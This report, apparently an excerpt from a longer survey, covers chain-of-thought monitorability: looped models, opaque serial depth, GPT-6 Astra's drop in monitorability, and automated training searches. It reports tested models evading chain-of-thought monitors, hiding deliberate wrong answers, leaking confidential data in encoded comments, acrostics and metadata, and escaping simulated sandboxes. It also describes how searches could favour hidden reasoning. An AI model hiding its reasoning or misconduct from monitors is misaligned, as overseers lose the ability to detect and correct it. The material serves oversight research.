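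Developers have practical reasons to want looped models. Geiping and colleagues point out that a looped model can learn from ordinary text, without demonstrations of written reasoning, and needs less memory than a model that writes at length. They also hope it can do kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a family of looped models, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their whole stack of layers four times. On most benchmarks they match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Looping made the models much better at combining facts but didn't help them store more, as looped and ordinary models both held about two bits per parameter.

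The Ouro models can also learn when to stop looping. Zhu and colleagues explain that if training minimizes only the prediction loss, the model ends up using the maximum number of passes on every token. Extra passes usually lower the loss a little, so training favours stopping late. The late passes then get more training and improve further. To prevent this, the researchers added a term that rewards varied stopping points. The strength of that term is a hyperparameter, so a search that minimizes loss could weaken it and increase hidden computation.

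Other designs carry hidden information from one token to the next. A recurrent network updates an internal state at each token and uses it to process the next one. In *latent reasoning*, a model reasons in internal states instead of text. Meta's COCONUT, for example, feeds the output of its last layer back into its first layer instead of choosing a token.

The full-bandwidth transformer outputs an ordinary token and also feeds the last layer's state back to the bottom of the network. One-billion-parameter models with this feedback matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and their written reasoning was often shorter. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token. Wang, Cai and colleagues could add it to a partly trained ordinary model for just the last quarter of training. In their simplified code, generating text with feedback differs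 from ordinary generation by one line.

An agent searching for a lower loss could therefore try this design with little compute, but the researchers had to take some care to get it to work. When they trained with at most one round of feedback, the model became unstable over longer runs. Adding a second round in 3% of the training batches made it stable.

### Counting the longest hidden path

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed comparing such designs by their *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through readable text. To measure it, they break the model down into a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers, and count the steps along the longest path. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Layers can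 contain very different amounts of work, and it isn't always clear what a layer is in a new design, so they count steps even though counting layers would be simpler.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs in parallel and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

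| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Running the second hidden layer twice would add another four steps, for a total of 13, and so would adding a separate third hidden layer of the same size.

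Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for Gemma 3 1B, where T is the length of the text in tokens. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. The figure for the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, is 11,662. These figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is impractical.

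They also released a program that calculates a bound on depth from a model's code. Its results are about 28% higher than the hand calculations, but it takes seconds and doesn't need a trained model. An automated search could therefore record this bound for every configuration before training it.

How depth grows depends on the design:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | In proportion to the number of layers, and slowly with the length of the text |
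| Recurrent network | In proportion to layers plus tokens |
| Latent reasoning | In proportion to layers times hidden reasoning steps |
| Hidden memory that persists between conversations | Without limit |

An ordinary model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does a very long computation, but the count of opaque depth restarts at every token because people can read the tokens. The full-bandwidth transformer's feedback adds a hidden path that runs from token to token alongside the text, so its opaque depth grows with the length of the answer. Wang, Cai and colleagues maintain that the feedback adds no serial depth during generation, since an ordinary model's computation also runs through every token it writes. That is true of total depth, so it does not contradict the growth in opaque depth.

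### Redwood Research's version

The result depends on which parts of the computation count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. A model's outputs count as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text, code or other media that people understand, and if developers haven't since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use its outputs as a code for something else. Ordinary post-training doesn't affect the result, so developers can work out the depth before training starts.

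For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is their width, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the depth is 64 × 86 = 5,504.

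| Change to the 64-layer model | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,504 |
| Text twice as long | 5,568 |
| Layers twice as wide | 5,760 |
| Twice as many layers | 11,008 |
| All layers run four times | 22,016 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 5,504,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in writing and has a depth above 17,000. Looping this 64-layer model four times would take it past 17,000. They estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by about 22% a year, so quadrupling it that way would take about seven years.

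A search that can change the number of passes could multiply a model's depth, while a search that varies only the width would hardly change it. But looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than its competitors, since 60 layers that run twice have about the same depth as 120 separate layers. Parameter Golf's looped models were much shallower than most large models.

The two definitions give different numbers for the same model. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 by Redwood's definition, 4,490 by Google DeepMind's hand calculation and 5,728 by Google DeepMind's program. Most of the gap exists because Redwood counts any function of two 32-bit values as a single step, so several simple operations can merge into one.

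Mixing the definitions can lead to false alarms. Google DeepMind's program gives a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open model, which seems to exceed Redwood's maximum of 17,000. If the ratio for Gemma 3 1B also holds for this model, its depth is only about 7,200 on Redwood's scale. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their architectures secret should report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

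### What extra loops did to written reasoning

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model could do, rather than how much it actually does. GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses looped layers, is harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models, but researchers disagree about why. Varying the number of loops in a single model while keeping its weights fixed is a cleaner test of looping's effect.

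Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang ran this test on the reasoning versions of the two Ouro models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). They compared the usual four loops with six and eight. The larger model has 48 layers, so going from four loops to eight raises the number of layer runs per token from 192 to 384.

The researchers added a cue to every question, across eight question types. In five types, the cue was the correct answer, which the prompt presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account. A separate language model then read the tested model's chain of thought and judged whether it revealed that the model had relied on the cue.

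A model may get a question right without needing the cue, and the score allows for this:

monitorability = (share of correct answers with the cue whose reasoning reveals its role) ÷ (smallest share of those answers that the cue must have caused),

with a maximum of 100%. For example, suppose a model answers a question four times without the cue and gets it right once, then answers four times with the cue and gets it right every time. The cue must account for at least three-quarters of the correct answers. If the reasoning reveals the cue's role in two of the four, the score is 50% ÷ 75%, or 67%.

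When the researchers told the models not to mention the cue, extra loops made the reasoning less informative on three types of question. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Question type | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 loops | Correct answers, 8 loops | Average tokens, 4 loops | Average tokens, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 10,276 | 10,592 |
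| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 7,693 | 8,033 |

Monitorability changed little on the other five types, which covered health, safety, general knowledge, preferences and legal judgments. The larger model showed a similar pattern.

Changes in accuracy and length don't seem to explain the declines. On science questions, the smaller model became more accurate and wrote slightly more while becoming less monitorable. Across 32 combinations of model, question type and instruction, changes in monitorability had no significant correlation with changes in accuracy or length, but with so few combinations the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation.

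It is also unclear how much of the declines is due to a reduced need to write. With more loops, the models more often left the cue out or presented it as a check on their own work, but this may be because they became better at following the instruction not to mention it. The logic result rests on at most 50 questions, because the researchers started with 50 and kept only those where the cue helped at all three loop settings.

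The biggest limitation is that Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang added the extra loops only at evaluation. The Ouro models were trained to reason with four loops, not eight. A model trained with eight loops might do more or less of its reasoning outside the visible text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about changing the number of loops in a trained model than about choosing a higher number before training.

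That narrower case also matters because an agent could search over the loop setting of a finished model. When instructed not to mention the cue, the smaller model answered 66.7% of questions correctly with four loops and 67.2% with eight, averaged over the eight question types. Accuracy alone would give a search little basis for choosing between the settings, though small differences could lead it to pick eight. Eight loops need about twice the computation, so a search that also rewarded speed would probably keep four.

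### Looped models compared with ordinary ones

If looping always hid reasoning, looped models should be less monitorable than ordinary ones. To test this, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models that had a similar number of parameters, stored layers or layer runs.

Nanbeige averaged 81.4% monitorability without an instruction to leave out the cue, above the ordinary models' range of 67.2% to 76.9%. With the instruction, it scored 78.8%, near the top of the ordinary models' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. It was the most monitorable of the seven models on logic questions, the question type on which extra loops had the largest effect in Ouro.

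This comparison is noisier than the Ouro experiment because the models differ in their training data, post-training and abilities. Two passes are also a modest amount of looping. The result is evidence against treating every looped model as hard to monitor, but Nanbeige might be even easier to monitor without its loop.

Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, found that the models gave fewer harmful responses as the number of loops increased, even beyond the four used in training. They also found that Ouro's reasoning traces were more closely aligned with its final answers than ordinary chains of thought are. But these traces are successive updates to the model's internal state rather than text, so a developer with suitable tools might learn from them, while someone who reads only the model's output can't. Fewer harmful responses also don't show that a model is easier to monitor. A search that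 judged safety only by a model's responses could favour extra loops even as the model's written reasoning became less informative.

### A new architecture that stayed mostly readable

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows that a large increase in apparent depth need not make a model much harder to understand. It is a text diffusion model, so it starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until it reaches an answer. Between revisions, it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the representations of the tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

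*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's depth with and without the assumption that people can read its intermediate states.

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

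The figure for opaque states is based on the maximum of 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce its depth to about a third of that figure.

Engels and colleagues tested which assumption was more realistic by restricting what the model could pass between revisions. At each position, they kept only the information about tokens with a probability above 3%. The model performed as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the discarded information for these tasks.

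They then used 800 prompts from real users to check what the remaining tokens were. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text. Most of the information passed between revisions was therefore guesses about the final text.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were also similarly monitorable on tests in which a monitor had to infer facts about a model's reasoning from its full response. This was true even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, and other research has found shorter chains to be less monitorable. But DiffusionGemma's responses usually spanned several blocks, which it writes one after another, like an ordinary model. The tests may therefore reveal less about reasoning within a block.

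Within a block, the order of reasoning can be hard to follow. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give its answer first. It first favoured 9, then worked through the reasoning later in the block and went back to change 9 to the correct answer, 8. Someone reading only the final text would see an answer followed by an explanation and couldn't tell that the explanation had changed the answer.

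In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the digit, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it. The final text therefore omitted a digit that the reasoning depended on, though a monitor with access to the intermediate revisions could still see it.

These results depend on DiffusionGemma's design. The model passes numbers between revisions that are built from ordinary token representations, which makes them easier to translate back into text. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or much more training on outcomes alone, could make these numbers harder to read.

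Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model despite these findings, because it didn't first learn to produce its intermediate states by imitating human media. They doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect those tools to work less well on larger models. Developers can apply Sheffield and colleagues' rule before training, while the experiments by Engels and colleagues required a finished model. The rule would be easier to use in an automated search, but it could reject an architecture that later turned out to be readable.

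### What the depth measure misses

A long chain of steps can be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers, which takes 200 steps in each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. Each of these calculations works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it cannot support elaborate hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the model's high depth to a flaw in their definition.

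The number of loops can also understate a model's depth. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory by letting different passes share stored results. Early passes on a new token can then use what later passes computed for previous tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this opens a hidden path from token to token, so depth grows with the length of the text even if each token gets only a few passes. An agent might adopt this change just to reduce memory use. A log that recorded the number of loops but not how they share memory would not show the increase in depth.

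Depth measures the longest path of hidden computation, not the total amount. If many deep recurrent models switched from sending one another text to exchanging internal states, the longest path might increase only slightly, while the total amount of unreadable computation could increase enormously. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking that total separately. Redwood Research has also proposed that companies share information about such communication alongside depth, including for internal prototypes.

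The connection to scheming is indirect. Sheffield and colleagues expect that scheming would take a lot of serial reasoning, which a shallow model would have to write down. Low depth would then make scheming easier to detect but not necessarily rarer. Even a shallow model might make a simple decision to behave well without writing it down. Carlsmith's example allowed ten serial steps for that reasoning, and even an ordinary model has thousands of steps before each token. However, the steps in these circuits are much smaller than everyday steps of reasoning.

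Finally, under Redwood's rule, a model's written reasoning counts as readable even if post-training makes it impossible to follow. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule because developers can't know before training how legible the reasoning will remain. A search over post-training settings could therefore make a model much harder to monitor without changing its measured depth.

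## GPT-6 Astra: a fall in monitorability with a disputed cause

Ouro is a small research model, but in September 2026 the question of whether looping hides reasoning arose for a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but found it substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't think looping is the reason.

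### The first reports and OpenAI's reply

The Information, a technology publication, reported at the start of September that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that only part of the network loops, and that the method can make a model cheaper to run. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and looping only adds computation before each token, so Kahn's description of the final answer as the only readable text a looped model produces doesn't apply to Astra.

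Safety researchers were alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and looping their models much more.

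Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He thought monitoring chains of thought could get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 position paper that recommended developers report changes like this one.

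On September 3, OpenAI reported the fall in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, which gave his explanation for the fall.

### What OpenAI measured

The main tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task, and the monitor judges whether the hint changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps the model took to solve a problem, or judges whether it cheated on a coding task.

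The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 72%, while one that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long chains |
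| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row exists because Astra's chains of thought are shorter, often leave out the evidence the monitor needs, and are more often empty or nearly empty. In three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where the researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. In these tests, the added information changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a seemingly independent reason in its chain of thought.

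Comparing chains of equal length can hide part of the problem. If a change in training made Astra less monitorable by shortening its reasoning, matching the lengths removes much of that effect. A developer who wants to know what a monitor will see in practice should instead compare the models at the same effort setting. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in almost every test.

Astra's better result for actions reflects a real improvement in two tests, where its final answers mentioned the added information more often. In a sabotage test, however, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was caught more often because it hid them badly. It usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, whereas Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata.

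### Control over the chain of thought

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. High controllability is a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran its own tests of Astra.

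| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that followed the instruction | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problems solved half the time without written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored only 1.7% on the first measure. In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

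The last row measures problems by how long they take people. Astra's figure is 8.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. AISI also had limited time and did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

OpenAI did test this, mostly by telling models to misbehave. When it told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to answer some questions about dangerous subjects wrongly, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. Part of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which had access to the full transcripts, caught almost none from either model. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one, so the chain of thought is hard to replace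 as a way to detect this kind of misconduct.

Astra did much worse when the hidden task needed long reasoning. OpenAI told it to write software while secretly solving mathematics problems that take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything always caught it. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

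These results are evidence about Astra's opacity and its ability to hide misconduct, but they don't show that it schemes. OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This result doesn't rule out scheming, though. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found a low rate of misbehaviour in its own tests but didn't regard it as substantial evidence either way, because Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

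### The case for and against looped layers

Looping is the most obvious suspect, since monitorability fell on some tasks when Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang added loops to Ouro.

Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra doesn't loop its layers nearly enough to replace written reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that ordinary scaling makes models 22% deeper each year. At that rate, depth doubles in about three and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and Astra. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 would therefore be unremarkable, whether its depth comes from loops or from separate layers.

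However, Astra's monitorability fell relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-4. If Pachocki's statement covers both models, it allows Sol to have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra double, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. Nothing suggests that the difference is this large. Outsiders also can't convert the statement into a number of steps, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture.

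OpenAI's denial in the system card is also limited to *controllability*. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in that trait, but looping should most directly affect a different one, the ability to reason without writing. Pachocki's remark about architecture was broader, but he was describing a general trend and gave no measurements.

### Better pretraining

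Pachocki's explanation is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in writing. The best evidence for this comes from *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in November. The study used two proxies for monitorability, which were controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. Base models (models that have had only pretraining) with lower *perplexity* were better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

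Perplexity is another way to express the loss. If a model's loss is L bits per token, then

perplexity = 2^L.

A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought.

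This finding matters for automated search whether or not it explains Astra's fall in monitorability. Autoresearch and Parameter Golf both ranked models by loss, and lowering the loss on a fixed text with fixed tokens also lowers perplexity. The finding is therefore evidence of a positive correlation r between a common search score and one form of opacity, but it is not evidence about scheming.

The correlation may not hold among the candidates in a single search. Base models from different generations differ greatly in size, data and loss, while the best candidates in a search may differ in loss by less than 1%. Among such similar models, the link between loss and unwritten reasoning could be much weaker or reversed. Wang, Low and colleagues also call both of their measures imperfect proxies.

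Better pretraining and looping can overlap as explanations. In Parameter Golf, looping lowered the loss of a model with a fixed file size. If it also lowered Astra's perplexity, some of its effect on monitorability would look like an effect of better pretraining. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This is compatible with Pachocki's account if Astra has few loops, but it makes architecture harder to dismiss as a cause in general.

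If unwritten reasoning depends only on perplexity, every way of reaching a given loss reduces monitorability by the same amount, and there is no reason to suspect any particular setting. But if some designs add more unwritten reasoning than their perplexity predicts, a search could choose one of them over an equally good alternative, and the score would not show the difference. draganover thinks architectural changes such as Astra's reported looping can have this effect.

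### Text about monitoring

Companies and researchers now publish a great deal about reading models' chains of thought, and models may learn from this text that their reasoning is monitored. The models might then write less of their reasoning, or write reasoning that looks innocent.

In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved roughly as this explanation predicts. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor but didn't ask Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning. However, OpenAI also told Astra in that message that the monitor couldn't see its tool calls or outputs, and a capable model could have worked out from that alone how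 to avoid notice. In the test with deliberate wrong answers, mentioning monitoring didn't make Astra harder to catch.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide some evidence that training documents can have such an effect. One model they studied had become less monitorable after training on synthetic documents. They partly or fully reversed such damage with further training that rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. Wang, Low and colleagues found that model-generated data can increase controllability, but such data isn't necessarily about monitoring. None of this shows what Astra learned from its own data, so this explanation has the least direct support.

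### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward Astra for good results. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability quickly decreases with more post-training, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. This is the clearest clue to when the change occurred, because it comes from following one model through training instead of comparing two models.

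OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on chains of thought to look good. Such pressure would be a simple explanation for the fall, because it would teach a model to control its chain of thought. The company had accidentally graded chains of thought in earlier training and later presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

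The pressure could also be indirect. Pachocki notes that models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and that OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions. The same weights produce the messages and the reasoning, so training a model to write careful messages may also teach it to write careful reasoning.

Training a model to be brief could also reduce its monitorability. One of the other models Bakker and Anwar studied had become less monitorable because its reasoning had been compressed. A reward for short answers doesn't depend on what a chain of thought contains, so a developer could truthfully deny grading its content and still make it less informative.

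OpenAI also found that controllability rises together with the ability to reason without writing. One may cause the other, or better pretraining may increase both. If pretraining is the cause, reinforcement learning might only bring out an ability that the base model already had.

### Other frontier models

AISI's December 2026 results suggest that the problem isn't unique to Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make models monitorable. Many of these are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

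In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over the reasoning they do show. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. OpenAI had found Astra's actions easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the two organizations used different tests, and Astra was easier to monitor partly because it was bad at hiding things.

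Better pretraining is a plausible explanation for a decline across many models, since every leading developer tries to lower its models' perplexity. The breadth of the decline is weaker evidence against looping as the cause than it seems, because developers rarely publish their architectures, so outsiders don't know how many other frontier models loop their layers.

### Equal ability with less written reasoning

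A search could reduce monitorability without changing the architecture if it favored short chains of thought like Astra's. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. They also found that a small model reasoning at high effort can match a larger model at low effort while being easier to monitor. However, the small model uses more computation in total.

The computation needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose that these two models, with made-up figures, solve the same share of problems:

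| Model | Parameters | Tokens per answer | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low effort | 100 billion | 500 | 1.0 |
| Small, high effort | 20 billion | 4,000 | 1.6 |

A search for the highest throughput at equal accuracy would select the large model, because the same hardware could produce 60% more answers with it. A monitor would then have only an eighth as much text to read. Because written reasoning lowers throughput, the search could favour models that write less of it even if its objective didn't reward hidden reasoning.

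The result depends on how many tokens the small model needs. It has a fifth of the large model's parameters, so it uses less computation whenever it needs fewer than five times as many tokens. If it needed 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000, it would use 20% less computation than the large model, and the same search would pick the small model, which produces more tokens. The trade-off that Guan and colleagues describe arises when the small model uses more computation.

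Logging average reasoning length would be an easy way to detect the difference between the two models, though length is only a rough guide to how informative the reasoning is.

### Tracing the fall to a setting

OpenAI noticed the fall because it ran the same tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding its cause is much harder. If M is a model's monitorability, the difference between the two models is

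M(Astra) − M(Sol) = A + P + D + R + I,

where A, P, D and R are the separate effects of architecture, better pretraining, text about monitoring, and reinforcement learning. I covers interactions, such as reinforcement learning having a larger effect on a model that already reasons well without writing. Measuring the two models gives only the total, and many combinations of the five terms could produce it.

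Each explanation needs a different comparison:

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Looped layers | Models trained on the same data with and without loops, compared at equal perplexity |
| Better pretraining | Base models with the same design but different perplexity |
| Text about monitoring | The same model trained with and without that text |
| Reinforcement learning | Versions of one model saved at different points in training |

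To measure the interactions as well, a developer would have to train all 16 combinations of the four changes with, say, five random seeds each, for a total of 80 models. No one would do this at Astra's scale. Developers could afford to do it with small models, but those may not reason or control their chain of thought well enough to show the effect. Using saved versions of a large model costs the least because they already exist, which may be why OpenAI's clearest finding concerns reinforcement learning.

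Outsiders can do much less. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so anyone can test an open model. But OpenAI hides its own models' raw chains of thought from users and provides summaries instead. AISI found up to 80% of these summaries missing on long simulated cyber tasks. OpenAI also has no plans to offer Astra without reasoning, so most outside researchers can't repeat the test on which Astra improved the most.

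*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that a measured fall in monitorability is useful even when its cause is unknown. The developer knows to rely less on chains of thought and to look for other ways of monitoring, but doesn't know which change to undo in the next model.

There is no public evidence that an automated search chose any of Astra's settings, so the case can't show that such searches reduce monitorability, but it does show how hard it would be to find the cause if one did. OpenAI presumably knows which settings it changed between the two models and why, yet it was still investigating the increase in controllability when it released Astra. If a search had changed dozens of settings for small gains in loss or speed, OpenAI might first have to work out which ones had changed. Outsiders have no list of the changes for Astra. With the configuration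 records of both models, they could at least rule out any setting that stayed the same.

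## Automated post-training: searches on task scores and on safety scores

OpenAI's clearest clue about Astra was that its controllability rose during reinforcement learning. AI agents have begun to choose the settings for this stage of training too. Some search for settings that raise a model's score on a task, and others for settings that improve its score on safety tests. A search on task scores can change how informative the model's written reasoning is without measuring that change. A search on safety scores does measure something that matters, but the agents can exploit errors in the measurement.

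### An agent that changes the settings during training

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to tune the reinforcement learning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After each stage of training, the agent reads the training curves, diagnoses a problem and changes several settings at once. It can resume from any saved version of the model, so it can abandon a branch that goes badly. Every 15 minutes, a second agent decides whether the current run could still beat the best score so far. This second agent stopped 62% of the runs early. The search keeps the branch with the highest score on up to 500 validation questions.

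| Task | KL coefficient at each stage | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.003, 0.005 | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Biomedical questions | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 | 31.6% | 42.6% |
| Music theory | 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.002 | 51.4% | 82.2% |
| General science | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.002 | 53.6% | 58.5% |

The scores rose by 9% to 140% in relative terms. They were 6% to 15% higher than those from a grid search, which tries every combination of settings on a short list. With only one stage of training, the music score fell from 82.2% to 72.8%. A developer who wants the best score therefore has a good reason to let an agent change the settings partway through training.

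### The KL penalty

The agent changed the KL coefficient in 12 of the 13 transitions between stages, more often than any other setting. This coefficient sets the strength of a form of regularization that holds a model near its earlier behaviour. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL,

where β is the coefficient and

KL = the average of ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y)) over the new model's responses y.

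P_new(y) and P_old(y) are the probabilities that the new model and the earlier one give to the same response. If the two models behave identically, every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. With unlimited training, the best trade-off gives each response a probability proportional to

P_old(y) × e^(reward(y)/β).

Suppose a model writes 99% of its solutions in reasoning that people can follow and 1% in a private shorthand. If both styles earn the same reward, the shorthand stays at 1% whatever β is. But if the shorthand earns just 0.005 more, a β of 0.001, the lowest value in the table, multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, and its share rises to 60%. With a β of 0.01, the highest value in the table, its share stays below 2%. These shares describe the optimum, which real runs stop before reaching, and programs calculate the penalty in different ways, so the example is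 a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The penalty compares only the two models' outputs. A schemer whose outputs exactly matched the earlier model's would incur no penalty, so a larger β does not select against it. The penalty also preserves the earlier model's faults, including any unreadable reasoning.

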